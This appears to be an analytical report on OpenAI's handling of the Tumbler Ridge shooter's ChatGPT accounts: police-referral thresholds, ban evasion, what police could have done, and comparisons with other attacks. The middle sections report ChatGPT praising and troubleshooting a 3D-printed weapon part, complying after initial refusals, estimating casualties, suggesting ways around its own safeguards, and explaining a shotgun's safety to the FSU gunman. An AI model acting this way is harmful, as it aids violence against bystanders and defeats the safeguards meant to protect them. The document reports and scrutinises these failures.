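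### The June 2025 facts against the test

With the chat logs still sealed, outsiders can apply the test only to what people have reported about them.

The first part is not in doubt, since the messages described gun violence. The second is likely but unproved, because the Wall Street Journal reported "scenarios" without identifying who the victims were meant to be, and the claim that they were "real people" comes from the plaintiffs.

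The evidence conflicts most on whether the threat was credible. The several days of messages, the alarm among some staff and OpenAI's stated reason for the ban all suggest that it was. But no public evidence shows that the June messages named a target or mentioned a gun she could get. On these facts, reasonable reviewers could have disagreed.

Imminence is the weakest part of the case for a referral. No public account of the June messages mentions a date, a deadline or a journey. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which relied on the Journal, reports that the activity did not meet the criteria for an "imminent threat". The plaintiffs' allegation, as Bond quotes it, describes a "credible threat" but not an "imminent" one. Even if they proved this, OpenAI could still be right that the activity did not meet its threshold.

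If so, the main fault was in the test and not in how OpenAI applied it. O'Leary's concession that OpenAI would refer the same account today supports this, since she attributed the change to criteria that no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. The June messages therefore probably lacked at least one of those details, and in 2025 that was enough to keep the case from the police. Yet OpenAI still describes its threshold in almost the same words, as "imminent and credible", which suggests that the decision depended less on the phrase than on how literally the company read it.

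### Undated plans and the case for waiting

Someone preparing an attack may get a weapon and study a building long before choosing a day, or may choose a day and never type it into a chatbot. A strict imminence test misses both cases, however much other evidence there is. Once a message does make it obvious that an attack is close, software has to flag it, staff have to read it, and police have to find the user in the little time left.

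Cheon and colleagues accept this criticism in part. They would normally require imminence, but would allow a referral without a date for the attack if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Public descriptions of Van Rootselaar's account mention violent scenarios but not preparations, so we can't tell whether it would have qualified in June 2025.

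There is still a good case for keeping some requirement of imminence. It limits guesswork because a reviewer who sees that an attack is close is responding to something in the conversation. Reporting a user because she might become violent next year requires a prediction about her character. Cheon and colleagues warn that looser criteria can lead companies to refer people for what they might do. Imminence also ties the referral to a harm that police can still stop. Officers know where to go if they hear that someone plans to attack a school tomorrow, but they have much less to act on if they hear that a teenager has written several disturbing scenes.

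A mistaken report to police harms people who confided something private. *Smith v. Jones*, an Alberta Law Review comment on the Canadian ruling of the same name, observed that clients' darkest secrets, which they most want to keep, are the ones open to disclosure. Geist (2026) similarly argued that holding chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations to police "creates its own risks".

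These arguments justify treating imminence as important, but they are much weaker reasons for making it decisive in every case. The Canadian court's approach of weighing the factors together seems better suited to a danger like this one. A vague remark with no date would stay private, while clear evidence that someone had a gun and meant to attack a particular school could go to the police even if no date was known. Reviewers would have to use more judgement and would sometimes get it wrong, but they already use judgement when they decide whether a threat is credible.

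### What the eight-month gap shows

In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. The killings therefore do not prove that OpenAI misjudged the timing. If anything, that gap is consistent with its claim that it saw no imminent plan.

But the gap doesn't prove OpenAI right either. Van Rootselaar may have intended an earlier attack and put it off, or she may have had no real plan until months later, and the date of the shooting doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the June messages were credible, because people who make serious threats often never act on them, and someone who is only fantasizing in June may form a real intention by winter. A fair assessment of the reviewers has to rest on what they had read by the time they closed the account.

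The gap does more damage to the idea that a company can safely leave unreported a threat that is not imminent. OpenAI's test covered only the near future, and the danger lasted beyond that.

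## What ChatGPT told the shooter, and the second account

Van Rootselaar used two ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's reviewers had seen only the first when the company decided not to alert police. Most of the conversations later reported in the press seem to come from the second account, which she used after the June 2025 ban. They show little about what the reviewers knew but are the best public evidence of how ChatGPT responded to her.

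### How much is public

Almost all of this material comes from two articles by Mark Follman that Mother Jones published on September 24 and November 19, 2026. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and had spoken to several people who knew about the matter. That makes his quotations more credible than if sources had only described the chats to him. But he hasn't named those people, and anyone who gave him material may have chosen which parts he saw.

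Follman's excerpts don't show how often ChatGPT refused the shooter or urged her to get help, or how much of the chat history had nothing to do with violence, though he acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back. The Canadian Press and other outlets repeated his quotations without adding independent evidence. The court is due to release most of the logs in three days.

The RCMP has probably had the conversations for months. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had shared the second account with police as soon as the company found it. In September, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark said every company the force had asked for data had complied, according to paNOW's *‘Horrifying’* (2026), a Canadian Press summary of Follman's first article. Clark did not confirm any of the quotations.

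### Before the ban

The Wall Street Journal had reported only that Van Rootselaar described gun violence over several days. Follman's September article added a possible target. According to paNOW's summary, OpenAI closed the account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a "famous real-world mall".

A real location would make the threat look more credible, and until then no one had publicly reported one. Reviewers who saw a real mall in the messages would have had more reason to worry than the Journal's word "scenarios" suggests. But people also set stories and games in real places, and a real location would not show that an attack was imminent.

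It is less clear where the detail about the mall comes from. Vennavally-Rao reports that Van Rootselaar used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and that ChatGPT then explained why OpenAI had flagged it. If the detail comes from that exchange, it may be based on her own description of the messages or on a guess by ChatGPT, which presumably could not see the reviewers' notes. The original June messages would be much better evidence.

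Press accounts also contain almost nothing about ChatGPT's replies before the ban. The public knows roughly what Van Rootselaar asked for in June 2025, but not whether ChatGPT gave it to her.

### After the ban

The most specific exchange dates from September 2025. According to *Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026), a French-language news report on Follman's second article, Van Rootselaar uploaded a photo of a weapon part she had 3D-printed, which carried the name "Jess". ChatGPT called it "super cute", praised the print quality, and later helped her with a problem in how it worked. The coverage does not make clear whether she used the part in the attack.

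ChatGPT also joined in her fantasies about a mass shooting. According to Owen, it told her it could not give instructions for violence but could discuss the psychological side. It refused to write a story about victims' suffering, then agreed when she asked again. Follman's September article similarly describes ChatGPT declining a question about a gun attack at a college, then answering it with an estimate of how many people an attacker might hit. Follman also reported that ChatGPT had suggested ways around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, it will be one of the most damaging claims against OpenAI.

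Armed with Reason (2026), in the newsletter *GVPanorama*, quotes a sentence from the November article saying that she also discussed homemade explosives and methods of suicide in this period. Someone reading the whole account would have seen a user who was thinking about killing other people and about killing herself.

Follman told Vennavally-Rao that "these accounts" held long fantasies about mass killings, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images the user had uploaded of violence against others and of self-harm. It is hard to tell which of this material came before the ban. If the images were in the first account, OpenAI's reviewers could have seen them in June, which would make the decision not to call the police look considerably worse, but images uploaded only later would have no bearing on that decision.

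In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but that people may still talk about violence in fictional ways. A dark story may therefore be allowed. Practical help with a weapon part is much harder to defend, at least when the same user has been fantasizing about shooting people.

However, it is unclear whether ChatGPT had access to her earlier messages when it answered her about the part. Many people own guns and work on them as a hobby, so a question about a printed part could look harmless in a new conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in an April post that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize such patterns. But the post appeared more than two months after the shooting, and OpenAI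 did not say how ChatGPT had handled such patterns in September 2025.

### How long the second account lasted

OpenAI has not said publicly when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. She was presumably using it by September 2025, when she uploaded the photo, unless she had an unreported third account. According to Follman, she last used ChatGPT on the day of the attack, when she asked about the timing of past shootings. That would mean she used the second account for at least four months, and for nearly eight if she opened it soon after the ban.

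O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account after the shooter's name became public, which means February 11, 2026 or later. The company's system for spotting people who return after a ban for violent activity had missed it.

OpenAI could have caught the second account by recognizing the user as someone it had already banned, or by flagging the new conversations for their content, as it had flagged the old ones. O'Leary said only that the first method had failed. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what it did about it. The company declined to answer any of his questions.

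If the software never flagged months of conversations about mass shootings, explosives and a homemade weapon part, its detection was much weaker than the June flag suggested. If it did flag them, either nobody read them or a reviewer read them and let the user continue. OpenAI says it did not know of the second account until after the shooting, as Bond reports. That could be true even if a reviewer had seen the messages without realizing whose they were.

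### Why a ban did not stop her

A banned user can open a new account, and the company then has to work out that both accounts belong to the same person. It can look for details that the accounts share, but relatives may use the same computer and unrelated people may have the same name. If the company acts on weak matches, it will ban innocent users, but if it waits for strong ones, it will miss people who change a few details.

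In its guidance for developers who build products on its models, OpenAI warns that blocking a user works only if the developer also stops that user from opening a new account. The same applies when OpenAI blocks a ChatGPT user.

A new account also helps a returning user because it has no history, and OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider a person's behaviour over time. Unless the company links it to the old account, someone it once thought too dangerous to keep as a customer looks like any other new user.

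The second account may have been unusually easy to connect to the first. Van Rootselaar apparently used it to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first account. OpenAI also found the second account once it knew her name, so it probably already held some information that could have linked the two. Searching for one named person is far simpler than searching for every returning user among hundreds of millions, and plenty of users presumably complain to ChatGPT about bans, many of them for trivial reasons. But few of those users can have been banned for describing gun violence, and a system built to find the ones who were missed a user who had apparently told ChatGPT about her ban.

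In February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of people who try to evade its safeguards, prioritize finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems are to possible violence. In April, OpenAI wrote that a ban "may include" closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones. By September, according to Vennavally-Rao, the company was saying it had improved its detection of repeat violators.

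None of these statements includes a figure for how many banned users come back or how many of them OpenAI catches, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection has improved. Even a perfect system would only keep banned users off ChatGPT. They could still use another company's chatbot, and that company wouldn't know about the ban.

### A missed warning or a product that contributed

People who blame OpenAI for the shooting make two claims: that the company had a warning and failed to pass it on, and that ChatGPT itself helped or encouraged Van Rootselaar to carry out the attack. The claims rest on different evidence, and both could be true.

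The first claim has firmer support because OpenAI has conceded much of it, including that it would refer the same account to police today. The claim does not depend on anything Follman found, though the reported detail about a mall would strengthen it.

His reporting does suggest that the more serious warning came later. In June 2025, as far as anyone has shown, Van Rootselaar had only described violence. By September she had apparently made a weapon part and photographed it. If she was already planning an attack, that was preparation for it, and Cheon and colleagues might accept such evidence in place of a date. Reviewers who saw both the fantasies and the part would have had a far stronger case for calling the police, so the failure to find the second account may have mattered more than the original decision.

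OpenAI may also have missed a chance to reconsider the first account. O'Leary's letter suggests that the company began loosening its referral criteria before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would not say exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before February 10, OpenAI had already banned an account that met the new criteria, and it either did not review the account again or did so without telling anyone.

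The claim that ChatGPT contributed to the attack relies much more on Follman's excerpts. If they are accurate, ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help with a weapon part, answered questions about killing people, and responded to her work with cheerful approval. According to The Canadian Press, Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue in these cases". She was describing what the parties dispute and did not find that ChatGPT had caused anything.

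The refusals show that ChatGPT had detected a problem with the requests, but a refusal protects no one if a second attempt succeeds. OpenAI could cite the refusals as proof that ChatGPT had safeguards and that the user worked hard to defeat them. In May, Mother Jones (2026) published a test in which ChatGPT still gave Follman advice despite OpenAI's promised improvements.

It is much harder to show that the conversations with ChatGPT affected what she did. She was describing gun violence before the second account existed, and police had dealt with her mental health crises as early as 2023. A person may also have encouraged her. The FBI alleges that James Bryant spoke with her daily from about August 2025. That period would overlap with nearly all the known use of the second account, so it would be difficult to say how much either Bryant or ChatGPT influenced her, even with every message available.

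ChatGPT could still have contributed to the attack without being its only cause, by solving a practical problem or by making a fantasy feel more acceptable. The full logs could help show what role it played. If ChatGPT introduced ideas that she later acted on, or kept a conversation about violence going when she was ready to drop it, the case against the product would be strong. If she already had each idea and ChatGPT mostly went along with it, the case would rest on the practical help and the failure to discourage her.

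OpenAI has said more about the missed warning than about what ChatGPT told the shooter. Most of O'Leary's letter concerns police referrals and repeat offenders. Her one commitment on the chatbot's behaviour was to emphasize de-escalation and direct users in distress to local help, and she did not describe what ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar. In April, OpenAI declared "a zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in violence. When Follman's articles described ChatGPT giving such assistance, the company did not answer repeated requests for comment from The Canadian Press in September and had no immediate reply in November.

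## What police already knew and what a report could have changed

A referral in June 2025 would have reached the RCMP, who already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had been to her home several times over her mental health and had once taken guns away. Mother Jones called the flagged conversations "far from the first warning sign". How much OpenAI's decision not to alert police mattered depends on whether its information would have led them to do something they had not already done.

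### Police and hospital contacts

In 2023, the year she turned 16, Van Rootselaar started a fire at home while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and police came to the house. The mother of one of the victims, who knew the family, later said that Van Rootselaar had tried to set a mattress on fire and burn the house down. Van Rootselaar wrote online that she had "a complete break from reality" after taking mushrooms that October. The Globe and Mail reported that she spent weeks in treatment that year in Prince George, several hours' drive away.

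Hospitals admitted the shooter more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, which allows doctors to detain patients who have not agreed to treatment. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history of Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that police had also taken her into custody at times for assessment. They last visited her before the attack in spring 2025, when she was 17, over concerns about her mental health, including self-harm. OpenAI flagged her account at most a few months later.

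The published accounts of these calls describe a teenager who was a danger to herself and, because of the fire, to her household. They do not mention threats to shoot anyone, which OpenAI could have told police about.

Few adults outside the family could have added much more. Van Rootselaar had dropped out of school at about 14, so a threat assessment that began with her teachers would have produced little recent information.

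### The seized guns

After the shooting, RCMP Deputy Commissioner McDonald said police had seized guns from the home under the Criminal Code and later returned them (Medicine Hat News, 2026). Officials said the seizure happened "a couple of years ago" and that police returned the guns after a successful court petition, according to Global News. Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer, told CTV News that people have a legal right to apply for the return of confiscated guns.

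A relative told The Globe and Mail that police returned the guns roughly a month before the attack. If that is right, police probably still had them in June 2025, and a report from OpenAI could have been in their files when the owner asked for them back.

There may have been other guns in the house. Van Rootselaar's mother, Jennifer Strang, held a valid firearms licence, and in August 2024 she posted a photo of about half a dozen guns in a cabinet. paNOW's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter’s mother were legal* (2026) reports that a retired RCMP weapons officer thought they had all been legal to own at the time. It is unclear whether the guns in the photo included the seized ones.

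It is disputed whether Van Rootselaar used a returned gun in the attack. On February 13, B.C. RCMP said that its officers had never previously seized the main weapon used at the school and that the gun's origin was unknown. It also said police had never previously seized the shotgun believed to have killed her mother and half-brother.

Evidence from the United States suggests otherwise. In October, The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) described the weapons in the FBI's complaint against Bryant. Trinh (2026), in *New details in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting fuel calls to ban SKS*, reported that Van Rootselaar had talked about using an SKS, a Soviet-designed semi-automatic rifle, in the attack, which does not prove that she did. In late November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used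 in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported a more direct claim from a court filing, alleging that the RCMP returned a gun she then used in the shooting.

Both accounts could be true. Police found two guns at the school, and the February statement covered only the main one, so the returned gun might have been the other. But the FBI described the SKS as modified, which fits the "modified rifle" that police recovered. If that rifle was the main weapon, either the RCMP or the filing is wrong.

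The RCMP made its statement three days after the attack, while officers were still processing both scenes, and it had already changed its description of one of the school weapons. The later filing presumably draws on more evidence, but it is still an allegation. The RCMP could settle the matter but has so far chosen not to. Its commissioner, Mike Duheme, wrote on September 23 that details of the guns would stay private during the investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details* (2026). An October 6 RCMP statement (2026), which did not mention the guns, said that withholding details did not mean investigators lacked answers and that they were protecting possible prosecutions in both countries.

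### What police could have done with a tip

Police would first have needed a name, which OpenAI could have included in its referral along with whatever else it knew about the account holder. Otherwise, officers would have had to ask a court for a production order, which generally requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit a crime. The RCMP applied for such an order in March 2026, seeking the name, date of birth, phone number, email address and billing details behind two ChatGPT accounts, according to CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). That test was easy to meet after the massacre, but it would have been much harder to meet in June 2025, when the only evidence would have been violent scenarios typed to a chatbot.

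OpenAI could probably have identified her, since it found her second account after her name became public. In a town of about 2,400 people, local officers would very likely have recognized her name.

Police would probably have visited the home next. Officers need no warrant to knock on a door and ask to talk, but nobody has to answer their questions. To enter without consent, they need legal authority, such as a warrant or an emergency that threatens someone's life. The June messages alone would hardly have justified forcing the door. A visit could still have been useful, because officers could have told Van Rootselaar's mother about the messages and asked where any guns were. But Van Rootselaar might have told them she was writing fiction, and they would have had little evidence to contradict her.

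Under section 28 of the Mental Health Act, police could have taken her to a doctor against her will only if an officer was satisfied that she apparently had a mental disorder and was acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others. The officer could have relied on information from someone else, including a report from OpenAI. Her history would have helped to show a disorder, but the danger requirement depends on how she was behaving at the time. Several days of violent messages might not have been enough to meet it if she seemed calm when police arrived. Fresh signs of self-harm would have made the case much stronger.

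An apprehension leads only to an examination, after which a doctor decides whether the patient needs to be in hospital. One medical certificate allows detention for up to 48 hours. A second can extend the stay to a month, after which doctors have to renew it. Van Rootselaar had already been through this system and come home. Another admission in June 2025 might have given her treatment that worked, but she would probably have left hospital well before February.

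A search for guns was a more promising option for police. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, a justice can issue a search warrant on reasonable grounds to believe that a person has a weapon and that, for the safety of that person or anyone else, it is not desirable for them to have it. The fire, the self-harm and the messages about gun violence together make a good case on safety, but possession would have been harder to show. Van Rootselaar had held only a minor's licence, which let her borrow ordinary rifles and shotguns for approved purposes and expired in 2024. Any guns in the house legally belonged to someone else, so police would have had to show that she could get at them, or that it was unsafe for an adult to keep guns in a house where she lived.

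A prohibition order under section 111 uses a similar safety test. A police officer applies to a provincial court judge, who can bar someone from having guns for up to five years. Such an order would have done little by itself, since Van Rootselaar could not legally keep guns anyway. But section 117.011 also allows a judge to set conditions on guns owned by anyone who lives with a person under an order. A judge could have told Van Rootselaar's mother how to store her guns, or perhaps to keep them somewhere else.

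Locking up the guns might not have been enough. The Canadian Press, citing the FBI complaint, reported that Bryant told officers Van Rootselaar had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hidden them in her room. If that is true, only removing the guns from the house would have kept them from her.

OpenAI referred cases to police only when it believed an attack was imminent, but none of these firearms powers has that requirement. The company was therefore withholding cases in which Canadian police might lawfully have taken someone's guns.

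In two later cases, police acted on online messages first discovered abroad. In March 2026, police arrested a 14-year-old in Manitoba after the FBI and Interpol alerted the RCMP to messages about school attacks, according to CBC News' *Manitoba teen accused of planning school attack now charged with conspiracy* (2026). The same month, police in British Columbia arrested a student and searched the student's home over alleged threats on Discord, paNOW reported. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had started looking into those threats in July 2025, about eight months before the arrest, which is about as long as the time between OpenAI's ban and the shooting.

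These cases are only a rough guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had reported the account in June 2025. Both arrests came just after Tumbler Ridge, when police had good reason to take such messages seriously. The suspects had also been writing to other people. Conspiracy requires at least two people, so someone planning an attack alone with a chatbot can't commit it.

### James Bryant and the others who knew

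If US prosecutors are right, James Cody Bryant knew far more about the attack than OpenAI did. Bryant, who is 30 and identifies as female, met Van Rootselaar in 2023 on Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats. In the complaint, the FBI says the two used Discord to discuss preparations for the shooting from November 2025 until the day it happened.

According to ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026), authorities allege that Bryant advised the shooter on which guns to use and how to kill more people, explained how to keep the plot secret, and sent money for a lighter meant for an explosive device. KIRO 7's *Bellingham woman charged in connection with deadly Canadian school shooting* (2026) adds that Bryant allegedly agreed to help broadcast the attack. The authorities say Bryant tried at various points to talk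 the shooter out of it but never told the police.

According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar asked on January 6, 2026, whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. Bryant allegedly replied that they would not tell anyone. Prosecutors also allege that the day before the shooting, Van Rootselaar said she did not want to go through with it unless she knew someone would livestream it. If that is accurate, a call from Bryant that day would have given police a target, a suspect and an imminent plan. Bryant is awaiting trial, and a judge denied bail in October.

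The mention of a mall may also mean that the June messages were closer to a plan than to fiction. Before the ban, she reportedly asked ChatGPT about a real mall, and her Roblox game simulated a mall shooting. She may have had a mall in mind for months before switching to the school. If so, a referral in June would have pointed police towards the wrong place.

| Warning sign | When | Who knew at the time |
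|---|---|---|
| Fire at home, then hospital treatment | 2023 | Family, police and hospital staff |
| Guns seized from the home | "A couple of years" before the attack | Police and the owner, later a court |
| Mental health call involving self-harm | Spring 2025 | Police |
| Messages about gun violence on ChatGPT | June 2025 | OpenAI |
| Photos of guns on a forum for violent videos | From about September 2025 | Other users of the forum |
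| Plans for an attack, sent on Discord | November 2025 to February 2026 | Bryant, according to prosecutors |

### Would a report have prevented the attack?

Premier Eby said after the Journal's article that "from the outside" it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. The best argument for his view is that the local police knew about a suicidal teenager and a house with guns, OpenAI knew about a user who kept describing gun violence, and nobody knew both. Either set of facts could describe many people who never hurt anyone, but someone who knew both would have had good reason to worry about a shooting and to deal with the guns first.

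Sceptics can reply that the police already had stronger evidence than anything OpenAI could have sent. They knew about a fire and repeated detentions, while nobody has shown that the June messages were more than words. The police had also taken guns from the home, but the guns were returned. If that history did not keep guns out of the house, it is fair to doubt that a report of a few alarming conversations would have. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that in many cases police received a report and "didn't react appropriately".

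Police already had warning signs about Van Rootselaar, but most of them suggested that she might harm herself. OpenAI's information suggested that she was thinking about shooting other people, which could have changed how an officer or a judge saw her access to guns. It might have mattered most when the guns' owner petitioned to get them back. A court that heard only about past mental health calls could reasonably have believed the crisis was over, but that would have been harder to believe if it had also heard about the mass-shooting scenarios from the previous summer.

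That argument holds only if the guns were returned after June 2025, as the relative said, and Van Rootselaar used one of them, as the November filing alleges. Both claims are still in dispute. If the RCMP's February statement is right, keeping the seized guns would not have denied her the main weapon. Police might still have found that weapon during a search, but only if she already had it. The coroner's inquest may be able to settle both points.

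A referral in June would also have come five months before the planning on Discord began, by the FBI's account, so officers who visited that summer might have found no plan. Their visit could have frightened her into giving up the idea, or led her to hide it better. Regular contact over the following months would have been much more useful than a single visit, but police or health workers might not have kept it up.

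Hindsight makes each earlier sign look like a step towards the shooting, which can lead to unfair judgments of everyone involved. Police in 2025 were dealing with a troubled teenager, and many families have had similar calls without anyone being killed. Hindsight can also mislead OpenAI's defenders, because the police's failure to stop the attack with the information they had does not prove that they would have failed with more.

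On the public evidence, a referral that named her would probably have led to a police visit. It could plausibly have led police to remove guns from the house or oppose their return, though that is much less certain. No one can reliably estimate the chance that a referral would have saved the eight people who died, but because OpenAI decided not to make one, police never had the opportunity to try.

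## The Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing and other attacks in which ChatGPT was used

Attackers are known to have used ChatGPT in at least three attacks before Tumbler Ridge, all in the first five months of 2025: a bombing in Las Vegas, a shooting at Florida State University and a stabbing at a school in Finland. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026), on the Finnish stabbing, links to a record of a possible earlier case, an October 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Las Vegas is the most useful comparison with Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had to defend itself publicly after both attacks, but against different complaints.

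### Las Vegas, January 1, 2025

Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel just before the explosives in it went off. The News International reported that the blast left seven people with minor injuries, and that the FBI believed he had no animosity towards Donald Trump and probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. Fortune (2025) reported that he had deployed twice to Afghanistan and left notes calling the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call" about the country's troubles.

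Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He had asked about shooting targets that explode when hit, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Police also released slides of his questions. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, some were about how explosives work and others were about where he could legally buy guns and materials along his route. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) dates a series of questions to the day before he rented the truck in Denver, so the use police described probably lasted days rather than months.

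OpenAI did not deny any of this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said ChatGPT had responded "with information already publicly available on the internet" and had "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities".

The point about public information has some merit. If Livelsberger could have found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT may only have saved him time. But public facts can still be hard to find or combine, and a commentary in Fortune (2025) noted that ChatGPT makes information easier to get. It also pointed out that the public knew what he had asked but not what ChatGPT had told him. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the answers went beyond public facts or how firm the warnings were.

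OpenAI also did not say in its statement whether the questions that drew warnings were flagged for human review. If ChatGPT warned Livelsberger, it had presumably detected something dangerous in his questions. A warning that only the user sees will not do much to stop someone who has already decided to act.

### How Las Vegas differs from Tumbler Ridge

After the Las Vegas explosion, people argued about the answers ChatGPT had given Livelsberger. Critics could only ask why it had helped him, because no one had reported that anyone at OpenAI read his questions before the explosion. The Review-Journal found that experts disagreed on whether ChatGPT's role was a cause for concern.

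The Tumbler Ridge dispute was at first about what OpenAI's staff knew. For seven months, the public knew that employees had read the messages and argued about calling the police, but knew almost nothing about ChatGPT's replies. The replies became a large part of the dispute only in September 2026, when Follman published his excerpts and other outlets reported on them, as in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026).

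The two complaints call for different remedies. If the main problem is what ChatGPT answers, OpenAI can train it to refuse more often, without reporting anyone to police. But a refusal does not make the user less dangerous. Even if ChatGPT had refused everything Van Rootselaar asked in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had her messages and needed to decide whether to tell someone. The defence that ChatGPT offered only public information is also irrelevant to that decision, because her messages were private.

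The contrast may be partly due to which facts became public. Las Vegas police published Livelsberger's questions within a week, while the Tumbler Ridge debate became public because people familiar with it told a newspaper. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Livelsberger's questions before the explosion, but if someone had, the public might never have found out.

A referral would also have been less useful in Las Vegas. Livelsberger asked his questions only days before his attack, but a reviewer could have known it was imminent only if he had mentioned a date or if the questions together made a plan obvious. A question about fireworks laws is harmless by itself. Even with a referral, police would have had very little time to find a man who was about to leave Colorado for Nevada. They would also have had little on file, since officials said he had no criminal record and was not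 under investigation. Van Rootselaar's attack, by contrast, was eight months away, and the RCMP already knew her. Police could have done more with a report about her, but OpenAI's imminence requirement gave its staff less reason to send one.

### Florida State University, April 17, 2025

A gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student whom police shot at the scene, is accused of the attack. A local television station, WCTV, obtained his ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026), WCTV reported that three minutes before he opened fire, ChatGPT told him how to take the safety off his shotgun, then offered to adapt the answer if his shotgun was a different model.

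This is the most direct public evidence of ChatGPT helping someone at the moment of an attack, but the answer may not have contributed to any of the injuries. The question was about a shotgun, while an AP report carried by PBS describes the gunman firing a handgun. He may have had both, or been unable to use the shotgun.

Other messages gave more warning. According to Orlando Weekly, Ikner began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2024, more than a year before the shooting. In the final hours, according to records described by WPTV, he asked about suicide, when the student union was busiest, and how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

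If OpenAI's rule against referring self-harm cases already applied that spring, a year of suicidal messages would not have led to a referral. The last questions, taken together, could well have met the test of a credible and imminent risk, but with three minutes left, a referral would probably have reached police too late, and the only response fast enough was for ChatGPT to refuse to answer.

OpenAI's defence closely resembled the one it gave after Las Vegas. Kate Waters, a spokesperson, said ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Her quoted remarks do not mention any warnings to the user. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation and said in his office's statement that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing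 charges for murder".

What OpenAI knew is also at issue in Florida, where prosecutors have subpoenaed its policies on reporting crimes (Fortune, 2026). The company says it found the gunman's account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to police, but it did not tell Orlando Weekly when it had done so. In court it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument suggests no employee had seen a clear plan, but it leaves open whether software had ever flagged the account.

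### Pirkkala, Finland, May 20, 2025

A 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. The Finnish outlet MTV Uutiset reported that their injuries were superficial, but the court found that he had meant to kill them and become famous for it. It convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment, because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. The public health authority ordered involuntary treatment, according to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*.

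Mother Jones, citing a CNN report based on court documents, wrote that the boy used ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare. In a manifesto he sent to a newspaper before the attack, he claimed to have prepared for six months, which could include time before he started using the chatbot. Police found hundreds of AI searches on subjects including stabbing, school shootings, police procedures and concealing evidence. Yle's account of the police evidence does not name ChatGPT, so some of the searches may have been made with other products.

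It is also unclear how much ChatGPT shaped the plan. Solea (2025), in *Prompted to Harm*, found it plausible but unconfirmed that the boy used ChatGPT to organize his checklist for the day. She warned that even some of the manifesto's beliefs might have come from the chatbot, since no technology can reliably identify which parts of a text an AI wrote.

Months of such questions would have given OpenAI more opportunity to notice the boy than it had with Livelsberger. It is not known whether OpenAI noticed him. The company has not commented publicly on the case and did not answer Mother Jones's inquiry.

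### The four cases compared

| | Las Vegas | Florida State University | Pirkkala | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Days, as far as known | More than a year | Nearly four months | Several days of flagged messages in June 2025; at least four months on the second account |
| Help sought | Explosives, ammunition, where to buy materials | Operating a gun, busy times on campus | Attack methods, past killings, concealing evidence | Violent scenarios; reportedly help with a weapon part later |
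| Flagged before the attack? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | First account yes; second unknown |
| Staff review before the attack? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | First account yes; second unknown |
| Did OpenAI tell police? | Unknown | Yes, after the attack; date unknown | Unknown | Not before the attack; two days after it, by CBC's account in Mother Jones |
| Harm | Attacker dead, seven people slightly injured | Two people killed, six wounded | Three girls injured | Eight people killed, two wounded by gunfire, attacker dead |

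Tumbler Ridge is the only one of these cases in which OpenAI is known to have reviewed the user before the attack. OpenAI has not said what its systems detected in the other cases, so it may have reviewed some of those users too.

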